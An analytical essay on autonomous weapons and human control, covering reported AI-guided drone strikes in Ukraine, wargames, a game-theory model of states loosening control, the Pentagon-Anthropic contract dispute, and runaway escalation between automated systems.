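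Ten Ukrainian quadcopters went to the front line in "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked them. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video", he said, as quoted in Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

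Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the drones cut their own link, so the people running the test gave up control in advance rather than losing it to jamming. On this account, people chose the area and the time, but nobody could approve, watch or stop an attack after launch. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw in the area, which suggests that a medic or a surrendering soldier would have had no protection.

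The evidence is thin. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and military officials did not answer the magazine's questions. Kokhanovskyy's account is at odds with the host government's official policy, which makes it slightly more credible, but it also advertises a product. The piloted drones recorded only the aftermath of the attacks, so their footage does not show which drone killed whom or what happened to the rest of the ten.

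Kokhanovskyy also said that the company had not repeated the trial. One academic consulted by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective. That is possible, but we can tell little about effectiveness from two soldiers and a truck without knowing what ten piloted drones would have achieved. The company may also have had legal reasons to stop.

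Officials at the press event said that humans make the final decision. Small Wars Journal describes Ukraine's policy as a ban on AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, that would forbid terminal guidance, which is widely used. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which fits practice better. The outlet also reports that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the rule. According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has since said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

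### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for an attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, although most of it also comes from one side. The New York Times reported on 24 August that a Russian drone had exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) lists the newspaper's sources as Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

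According to Meduza's summary of the Ukrainian experts' evidence, the drone was a Molniya, an inexpensive model shaped like a small aeroplane, and flew in a group of about six. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of them transmitted a radio signal. They contained small Nvidia computers, which Ruberry, in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), says are not sold in Russia but are available through resale markets. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so the experts could access terrain images that helped it stay on course and code that they said showed which kinds of targets it would recognise and attack.

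The missing antenna is the strongest part of this evidence, because a drone that cannot receive commands cannot be given approval to strike or ordered to stop. Its absence alone does not show how the drone chose what to hit, since a simple missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. We depend on the Ukrainian reading of the code for that. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

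The experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then selected a target there, such as propane tanks. If so, people set much tighter limits than in the Bakhmut test, because they chose both the site and the kind of object, though the drone still chose which particular tank to hit.

CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel, so the software may not have picked the wrong target. An operator with working video might have steered over the wall or turned away on seeing people nearby, but might also have continued the attack. People had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, where exploding propane tanks could have killed more than three people.

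In *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026), Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses both cases to argue that the law has a gap. Once jamming cuts off a drone, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, and a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that human control is then "reduced to an illusion" and that nobody can verify what the drones saw, even afterwards.

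The worry about prosecution seems right, but "illusion" is too strong as a general description. Someone who confines a weapon to one military site for ten minutes has exercised real control, and a court could ask what that person should have foreseen. Verification is also sometimes possible. In Zaporizhzhia, several drones failed to explode, and investigators could open their computers. But that depended on luck and poor security, and investigators cannot tell from terrain images and code what a particular drone's camera detected in its last seconds. The criticism is much stronger against a weapon that will attack anything in a large area, because its users have little idea what they are approving.

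### Remote control and autonomy in a wargame

Militaries in Ukraine have adapted their drones to jamming during the war. RAND, an American research organisation, tried to compare remote control with full autonomy in advance, using armoured vehicles in a wargame. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) used a modified commercial tabletop game about ground combat. Players commanded companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers or more, on an American "Blue" side and a Russian "Red" side. The researchers changed the rules and combat statistics to give Blue robotic vehicles that were vulnerable to countermeasures such as jamming.

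The participants played two games. Blue had remotely operated vehicles in one and fully autonomous ones in the other, which was set in the 2030s (Keller, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...*, 2021). Red had conventional armoured vehicles in both. The players discussed what the robots could do and changed how they used them as the games went on.

Compared with autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages that Red could easily exploit. Red could jam the link or, as Keller notes, effectively disable the robots by destroying the crewed vehicles from which people controlled them. Todd Willert, who managed a US Army robotic vehicle programme called Project Origin, told Breaking Defense that an enemy can attack the vehicle, its operator or the link between them. If a vehicle fights without a link, the enemy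 can attack only the vehicle itself.

Players used the robots for armed reconnaissance and often openly as bait. Commanders will probably worry less about a broken link to a machine they already expect to lose, though they may worry more if it can still fire.

The experiment cannot show how large the advantage of autonomy would be. The researchers ran only two games and decided themselves how well the imagined AI worked and how badly jamming hurt the remote vehicles, so any weakness they wrote into the rules was likely to appear in the result. Red could also stay in place because the game gave the sides relatively limited reconnaissance and artillery, and a more mobile battle might have tested the machines differently. The journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues' *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence* (2025), says that the Army did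 not envision vehicles that detect and engage targets without human intervention, and that future work could make the game more realistic. The finding that links are a weakness is believable, since the war in Ukraine has shown the same thing. But RAND compared remote control with full autonomy, and Ukraine's experience suggests that a third option, approval by a person followed by terminal guidance, may be more important.

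### Would defending Taiwan require weapons without a link?

The Belfer Center study makes the stronger claim that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan. China is close to the island and could jam communications around it, while Chinese guns, missiles and other defences would destroy many of the weapons sent against China. The United States would therefore need large numbers of cheap, expendable weapons that can finish a mission without communications. Partly to meet this need, the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems.

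The argument is stronger where distances are longer than in Ukraine. Suppose a person approves an attack on a ship 300 km away. A missile at 250 metres per second takes 20 minutes to arrive. In that time a ship moving at 20 knots can travel about 12 km, so it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 480 square kilometres. A cheap drone at 50 metres per second takes 100 minutes, and the circle grows to about 12,000 square kilometres. The drone would have to search that area and pick out the right ship, and if it attacks a similar one instead, the original approval means little.

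One alternative is to use faster missiles, which leave a smaller area to search but usually cost more. Another is to restore the link briefly during the flight. If the missile receives the ship's latest position when it is 50 km away, the area to search shrinks from 480 to about 13 square kilometres. With the same update, the slow drone would still have to search about 330. To block the update, China would have to jam the right place at the right moment. Satellites or relay aircraft can make that difficult, although China would try to disable them too. Taiwanese forces could launch terminally guided or fibre-optic drones from the coast against landing craft a few kilometres away, but fibre is of little use to an American ship hundreds of kilometres away.

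These alternatives would not cover every attack. If China destroyed the satellites and kept relay aircraft away, a weapon that could not search by itself might be useless against ships far out at sea. In an invasion, a commander could at least limit a weapon that searches by itself to attacking warships and landing ships in a defined stretch of water, which most civilian vessels would presumably have left. So there is a good case for some weapons that can finish an attack without a link, but a weaker one for weapons that choose freely among everything they find.

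The study, whose timeline of the programme ends in December 2024, estimated that fully autonomous weapons suited to Taiwan were at least five years away. Real data from Chinese exercises are too limited to train the weapons for a large war, so developers would have to rely partly on synthetic data. According to the study, China's most likely strategy is a blockade, and the United States would be unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against one because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding how the AI reaches its decisions. Policymakers would probably confine the weapons to jobs such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines.

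*Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day wargame with long-range undersea drones that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, ran in November 2025. Radio travels poorly through water and a transmission can reveal a drone's position, so the drones communicated little and relied heavily on plans and autonomous actions programmed before launch. The American team used them to watch Chinese forces, clear mines and attack ships.

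In the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, the drones contributed significantly to the fighting by swarming and sinking Chinese ships. In the shallow, narrow Taiwan Strait, China destroyed them faster than replacements could arrive. At the northern end of that strait, they were the main American force directly contesting Chinese control, because the American team did not want to risk its few attack submarines. Garlauskas concludes that large numbers of such drones would be useful but not decisive, if they were part of a wider operation planned in advance. This was one game, in which a control team decided the outcomes from assumptions about drones still in development. It supports buying some of the drones but does not show that Taiwan's defence depends on them.

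Weapons without a link could have made one incident in the same game harder to manage. After a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel, the frigate exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an undersea drone. The Chinese team assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases on Taiwan. If Washington had tried to calm the situation by ordering its drones to hold their fire, each drone would have received the order only when it next made contact. For a drone that checks for messages once a day, that could take almost 24 hours.

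## Why competition pushes states to loosen control

Jamming gives a military a reason to let weapons choose their own targets even if its enemy never does the same. A government may also loosen its control because it fears that a rival will do so first and win the opening battles, even if it wants every state to keep people in control of attacks.

### A choice between keeping and loosening control

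Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or loosen it by letting weapons fire at whatever fits a stored description. If both keep control, each scores zero. If only one loosens control, it gains *a* from having faster weapons, and its rival loses *b*. Any state that loosens control also has an expected loss of *k* from accidents with its own weapons, such as shooting down its own aircraft. If both loosen control, neither has the faster weapons, so each only loses *k*.

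If a government expects its rival to keep control, it gets *a* − *k* by loosening control and zero by keeping it, so it loosens if *k* is less than *a*. If it expects its rival to loosen control, it loses *k* by loosening too and *b* by keeping control, so it loosens if *k* is less than *b*.

The table uses a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, in arbitrary units. The loss is larger because losing a fleet to a faster enemy probably hurts a state more than winning the same battle would help it.

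| Accident cost *k* | Score for loosening alone | Score for keeping control while the rival loosens | Score for each if both loosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −6 | −2 | Both loosen |
| 5 | −1 | −6 | −5 | Both keep control or both loosen |
| 8 | −4 | −6 | −8 | Both keep control |

When accidents lower a state's payoff by 2, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by loosening control, whatever its rival does, so both loosen and end at −2, although both would have ended at zero if neither had loosened.

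When accidents cost 5, a government that trusts its rival to keep control will keep it too, because loosening alone would leave it at −1. If it expects the rival to loosen, it prefers −5 to −6 and loosens as well. Mutual restraint and mutual loosening are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that the rival loosens, loosening is the better choice when

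*p* > (*k* − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

With these numbers the threshold is one half. If the loss from accidents is 4.5 instead of 5, the threshold drops to one quarter, so a fairly modest suspicion would be enough to end restraint.

When the loss from accidents is 8, each state keeps control even if it is certain that its rival will not. In a less familiar case, if the gain from loosening alone were larger than the loss from being left behind, and *k* lay between them, one state would loosen control and the other would keep it and accept being left behind.

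These scores leave out the harm a state suffers from its rival's accidents. Suppose each state's accidents also lower the other side's score by 3. In the first case, if both loosen control, each then scores −5 instead of −2, but neither changes its choice, because it suffers the rival's accidents whatever it does. If an accident could start a war, most of the harm may fall on the other side, and two states that each calculate correctly can still take far too much risk. An agreement between them could change these scores.

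The model also treats control as all or nothing, but a navy can stop requiring human approval to fire at incoming missiles and still require it for everything else. The values of *k*, *a* and *b* also change with events. In peacetime, a few seconds' advantage is worth little and a mistaken attack might start a war, so *k* is probably larger than *a* and *b*. Once a war has begun, speed is worth more and another accident may matter less. A government can therefore sincerely commit to human control in peacetime and abandon it in the first week of fighting.

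### Arms racing and hidden software

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to cause an arms race and make crises less stable. In the model's terms, they think *a* and *b* are large, because a weapon reacts sooner if it does not wait for a distant operator. They quote Bob Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only in areas that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But Work also expressed a fear of *b*, adding that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

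Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to spread easily. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, combined with parts that civilian industry already sells, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large state programme. The ordinary Nvidia computers in the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia fit that prediction. If other states can catch up quickly, the state that loosens control first gains only a brief advantage, but the accident risk remains.

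Altmann and Sauer's argument that an arms race can lead to a crisis relies on swarms, large groups of small drones that coordinate among themselves. Swarms would be cheap and hard to stop, and would put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, so each side would have a strong incentive to attack first. However, remotely controlled drones can also be cheap and uncrewed, so those advantages are reasons to buy drones, while only the gains in speed, coordination and radio silence are reasons to loosen control over them. Altmann and Sauer accept that militaries have a reason to keep people involved, because the weapons could kill their own side's forces faster than anyone can intervene. They therefore take *k* into account but expect the pressure for speed to outweigh it.

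In *When Speed Kills*, Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who ran the automation-bias experiment with Lauren Kahn, examines how autonomous weapons' potential for faster operations and less human control could affect arms races and deterrence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that states cannot directly observe how much autonomy another state's system has. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference between more and less autonomy might be one checkbox on a screen, and that a state could change the software back minutes after an inspection.

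Hidden software is most harmful in the middle case of the model, where restraint depends on trust, because a government that has kept control cannot easily prove it. If its rival puts the chance that it has loosened control at 60%, above the threshold of one half, the rival loosens control, and both states end up worse off than if both had kept it. Secrecy could occasionally slow a race, since a government that never learns of its rival's new software has no reason to respond. But secrecy probably speeds up a race more often, because military planners tend to assume the worst about what they cannot see.

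### Commanders want weapons that work

The main counterargument is that an unreliable weapon gives a state little advantage. As Horowitz puts it, "Militaries want their systems to work", and they like to keep full control of their weapons, particularly the most destructive ones. He reports that the difficulty of fully testing AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. He knows the Pentagon's procedures first-hand because he worked on emerging capabilities there from 2022 to 2024, but other militaries may be less careful.

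This reply is stronger than it first appears because unreliability affects all three numbers. A weapon that attacks decoys and friendly aircraft does more harm through accidents, wins fewer battles, and gives a rival less to fear. Suppose that poor reliability cuts the gain from 4 to 2 and the loss from 6 to 4, while the harm from accidents is 5. Both states then keep control, whereas with the original gain and loss, the same harm from accidents would leave them in the unstable middle case.

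Engineers are working to make these weapons more reliable. As accidents become rarer, both the gain and the loss grow, so restraint that rests only on unreliability will end at some point. Commanders may also give some accidents more weight than others. An army that tests mainly for friendly fire might consider a weapon reliable if it never hits its own side, even if it sometimes hits foreign civilians or a radar that the enemy needs for nuclear warning.

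Governments act on their beliefs about accidents, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the true accident cost is 8 but both governments believe it is 2, both loosen control and end at −8, the worst result in the table. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about the right amount. He attributes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to too much trust. As an example of too little, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. On this view, the danger is greatest when officials are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. If progress is very slow, they won't deploy it, and if progress is fast, engineers may fix the flaws before deployment.

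The writers disagree less about the logic than about how much harm to expect from accidents, who estimates it and how quickly it is falling. Nobody has measured these things. Horowitz, writing about AI in nuclear systems, says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim.

### Confidence in surviving a first strike

Horowitz also argues in a 2026 article that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on its confidence in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines would survive does not need a machine that launches missiles within seconds, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal, or its leaders, in the first hour may be tempted by automation.

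With a secure second strike, being slower than the rival is no longer a disaster, so *b* is lower in the model. If the loss from an accident is 5, cutting *b* from 6 to 3 moves both states from the unstable middle case to one in which each keeps control.

In 2016, while the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand, who led the command responsible for the country's nuclear bombers, said he liked having "the man in the loop", especially for the nuclear mission. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan could be more tempted by automation because they may see their arsenals as vulnerable.

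Horowitz calls Russia a large caveat to this argument. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon, which in theory could wait near an enemy coast for years. Experts dispute how close it is to deployment and even whether it exists. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in a second strike is only one influence on whether a state loosens control.

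The type of government may also matter. An autocrat who distrusts the army may not want to give decisions to machines either, since that also means giving up some personal control. But Horowitz thinks the same distrust could eventually make machines more attractive, because a few loyal people could run a large robotic force.

This argument about nuclear systems does not carry over easily to a navy's drones. Surviving submarines would not save a destroyer from a missile 18 seconds away. A government that feels safe from nuclear attack might even take more risks in a conventional war, which deterrence theorists call the stability-instability paradox. Horowitz does suggest one link between conventional and nuclear systems. If AI makes conventional war faster, leaders may fear losing before they can decide about nuclear weapons, and may authorise subordinates or machines in advance to launch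 them. But he adds that this is open to doubt because nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat.

### Wargames with vulnerable nuclear forces

Pre-delegation means giving authority to attack in advance, under stated conditions. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame in which some players chose pre-delegation because they feared losing control of their own weapons. The game had 580 players in 115 teams of four to six people. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized the region. In the second, it invaded the rest of the country and prepared its nuclear forces.

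The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably use a cyberattack to stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Some could use such a cyberattack against the enemy. Others were both vulnerable to the attack and able to use it, and the rest were neither.

None of the teams that had only the weakness used nuclear weapons in either scenario, though they should have been the most likely to use them if vulnerability pushed states to strike first. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams with both the weapon and the weakness. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said that it made them more restrained. Several doubted that their weapons would work at all.

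But some vulnerable teams gave up control over retaliation to protect their ability to carry it out. One planned to disconnect its command system and bring it "to an autonomous level". Another, which had both the weakness and the weapon, told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to inform the enemy. Under that order, a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to pre-delegation or automation. They base this on reading the teams' written plans, so it is less precise than their figures on nuclear use.

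The keep-or-loosen model leaves out deterrence as a motive for loosening control. A team that announces it has given up control hopes to persuade its enemy that a cyberattack would be pointless. A state with this motive loosens control even if it gains no speed by doing so.

These results come from people playing through a fictional nuclear crisis without a live opponent. Players never learned whether the other state had automated its forces, so the game tested fear of vulnerability more than competition. The researchers also deliberately made the cyberattack far more powerful than a real one would probably be. An accident with conventional weapons would do less harm, which might make pre-delegation more common, but the stakes that led these players to pre-delegate would usually be lower too.

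### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government fought publicly with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over who could rule out autonomous weapons. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, allowed the military to use it for work including intelligence analysis and cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

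On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and gave it three days to drop them. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. That law lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

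Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for a separate designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant one.

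Anthropic's argument was largely about *k*. In a statement quoted by Built In, it said that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would "endanger America's warfighters and civilians". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical for national defence, so the company objected to their present reliability and did not rule out using them in the future.

Officials mostly answered the separate question of who should decide. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, concluded that the military could not leave its rules and policies in one company's hands. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted AI weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

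Both positions can be sincere, because a government may have no plan to loosen control and still want to be able to do so quickly, particularly if it thinks a rival might. But wanting that option is weaker evidence for the arms-race argument than actually loosening control. A dislike of suppliers' vetoes would also explain the Pentagon's conduct about as well as fear of a faster enemy would.

The dispute also had less effect on weapons than its tone suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) stated in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading model of this kind, in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's restriction was only a contractual promise, because the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the military used its model.

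American policy already permits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a special approval process, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise the required judgment by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets. The United States could therefore field weapons under much looser control without changing its stated policy. Congress has some means of noticing such a change, because the Pentagon must report any revision of the directive within 30 days and, every year until 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

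In this case, competition between companies rather than states weakened a limit. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A company that keeps a restriction can lose the contract to one that drops it, much as a state fears losing a battle to a less cautious rival. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that the Pentagon's deals with other firms appeared to give it more control over how it used their models, but that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

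The war with Iran raised the stakes, as the model would predict. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

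### Chinese and Russian programmes

If rivals push each other to loosen control, American officials will pay most attention to China and Russia. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that both countries had said they would begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. The United States planned to start sooner, partly through the Replicator programme.

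Such targets show that the three governments want more automation, but not how much human control each will give up. A remotely flown drone and one that selects its own targets both count as uncrewed systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their software does and whether anyone has used its autonomous modes in combat. They add that militaries and manufacturers now use "human in the loop" even for a person who only presses a button. A state could therefore loosen control without announcing it.

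The public evidence on China consists mainly of plans. China has made its Wing Loong drones a focus for upgrades that would reduce the need for a remote operator, though such upgrades might automate only navigation. It also intends to make its forces much more autonomous over the coming decades. Horowitz notes that China has joined the United States, Britain and France in stating that AI will not make key decisions about nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover conventional weapons. This evidence does not establish that China has fielded a new weapon that attacks without human approval, but it does give American planners reason to worry.

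Russia has used weapons with more autonomy. Its Lancet loitering munition carries an Nvidia computer that tracks targets by itself, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The computer may only guide the munition in its final approach to a target an operator chose. The Zaporizhzhia drone is stronger evidence of autonomy, because it reportedly had no antenna for receiving commands. Russia says each state should decide what form human control takes, so it could argue that choosing the site and type of target before launch was enough control.

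Even that drone is hard to attribute to competition. Ukraine jams Russian drones heavily, so a drone that needs no signal is useful to Russia whether or not Ukraine's own drones wait for a person's approval.

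## When opposing autonomous systems respond to each other

If two rivals both loosen control over their weapons, those weapons may react to each other. A runaway exchange, often called a "flash war" in the literature, is a cycle in which opposing automated systems respond to each other faster than people can stop them. No runaway exchange between states is on record, so the argument that one could happen relies on reasoning about how such systems would interact, a comparison with a stock market crash, and a few wargames.

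### Two systems that both work as designed

Suppose states A and B guard a border with drones, and the wind blows one of A's surveillance drones towards the line. B's software detects the approaching drone and launches two interceptor drones. A's software detects two fast objects closing on its drone and launches three interceptors to protect it. B's software then detects three approaching drones and launches four or five more interceptors. Both systems have worked as intended, and each government could truthfully call its launches defensive. The exchange grows because each side's software treats the other's defensive launches as attacks.

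Human crews can get into the same kind of spiral, but they can also doubt what they see. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a commander can order people to defend themselves but not start a war. People can act sensibly on such a vague order, and he is not confident that AI systems would. Thousands of people are also very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas weapons with identical software may do so, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), published by CNAS, the American think tank where Scharre works.

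Defense One (2015) compares the danger to a 2011 price war on Amazon between two booksellers who used software to price the same book. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.27 times its competitor's, perhaps because the seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round, until one copy cost more than $23 million. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so there was time for someone to stop them, but nobody checked for weeks.

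Either bookseller could have found the problem by testing the two programs together. States can't easily do this, because B will not give A the software that controls its weapons. A can test its drones against a guess at B's, but the guess may be wrong in a way that matters. Leys adds that designers can't solve the problem by making a weapon perfectly predictable, since a more adaptable enemy weapon could then exploit it. He also doubts that experience will help much, because each side will keep deploying newer systems, and lessons from an encounter between two old ones may not apply to their successors.

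### How fast an exchange could grow

A simple model shows what the danger depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real system. Suppose each response is *g* times as large as the last and follows it after *c* seconds, and people need *H* seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and halt it. By the time they do, the responses have grown by

growth = *g*^(*H* ÷ *c*)

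| Growth per response, *g* | Time between responses, *c* | Time people need, *H* | Responses before the halt | Last response compared with the opening launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 s | 180 s | 9 | 38 times as large |
| 1.5 | 20 s | 60 s | 3 | 3.4 times as large |
| 1.5 | 60 s | 180 s | 3 | 3.4 times as large |
| 0.8 | 20 s | 180 s | 9 | About an eighth as large |
| 1.5 | 600 s | 180 s | 0 | No response |

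With ten minutes between responses, people intervene before the first reply. If *g* is below one, the exchange dies out even if nobody intervenes. But *g* might be above one for ordinary reasons. Air defenders, for example, often fire two interceptors at a target to be surer of hitting it. If both sides did this with drones, and each side's sensors counted the other's drones as new threats, *g* would be 2, and the ninth response would be 512 times the size of the opening launch.

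Three minutes may be too little time for people to stop an exchange they did not expect. On the Gettysburg, the officer responsible did not give the order to cease fire until almost five minutes after the radio warning. At 280 seconds, the growth in the table's first row would be about 290-fold instead of 38-fold. CNAS describes a longer delay at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Several failures and automatic safety responses followed one another within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that someone had left a cooling valve closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. They took this long because one indicator light had failed, a repair tag covered another, and the control room had about 2,000 alarms, not because they were careless.

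Automation can also shorten *H*. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that systems that process information quickly could give leaders more time in a crisis. A display that showed officers within ten seconds that their drones and the enemy's were reacting to each other would help a great deal, provided the officers believed it and could still communicate with the drones.

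Growth depends on *H* divided by *c*, so a slow exchange can also escalate before people can stop it if their orders arrive even more slowly. Suppose two sides' undersea drones react to each other every four hours, but each drone checks for messages only once a day. Six responses could occur before a drone received an order to stop, and with *g* at 1.5, the sixth would be 11 times as large as the opening attack.

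### Flight time, ammunition and range

The formula sets no limit on growth, but each side has a limited supply of weapons. If B opens with two drones, the last response in the 38-fold case would need 77, and the two sides would have launched about 227 in all. If each has only 40 drones in the area, both will have launched nearly all of them after 140 seconds. The shortage limits the damage but does not restore human control, because the exchange ends 40 seconds before anybody could have halted it. The loss of 80 small drones would not be a war, but it could lead to one if some of them hit a barracks or if the loss left a stretch of border undefended.

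Flight time slows an exchange only if each system waits for the other's weapon to come close before responding. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, while a missile flying at 250 metres per second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 km. But if A's system responds as soon as its sensors detect a launch, the next response may begin within seconds, while the missile is still far away. Range also limits how far the exchange can spread, since weapons that can fly only 10 km cannot carry it to another part of the border.

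Engineers can also limit the exchange by building a rule into a weapon. If B's software never launches more drones than it has detected, B's responses cannot add to the growth.

In this model, either side can also end the exchange alone by ceasing fire, because the other side's system then has nothing left to respond to. This is hard to do because the side that stops must take the latest and largest wave without firing back, and its officers can't be sure that the enemy's weapons are only reacting. If those weapons are also searching for targets, they will keep attacking.

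### Where a runaway exchange is plausible

Small drones fit the model best because they are cheap and numerous, they meet at short distances, and an interceptor looks much like an attacker. But both sides would need systems that launch without waiting for approval, and Scharre noted that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely.

In air defence, the danger depends on what the defensive weapon threatens. When a Phalanx shoots down a missile, its shells fall into the sea. They would not trigger a response from an enemy system, so *g* is zero and the exchange stops. An analysis by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan likewise treats escalation as less of a concern with air defences than with offensive systems, although air defences may still shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake.

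Radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy could set off a more dangerous chain of automatic responses. Suppose one of state A's air defence batteries switches on its radar to look at an unknown aircraft, and one of state B's Harpys, waiting overhead, dives at the radar. Neighbouring batteries automatically switch on their radars to shoot down the Harpy, which gives B's other Harpys more targets. Within minutes, A could lose much of its air defence in the area, even though neither government had decided to attack. A's leaders might then think that B was clearing the way for bombers.

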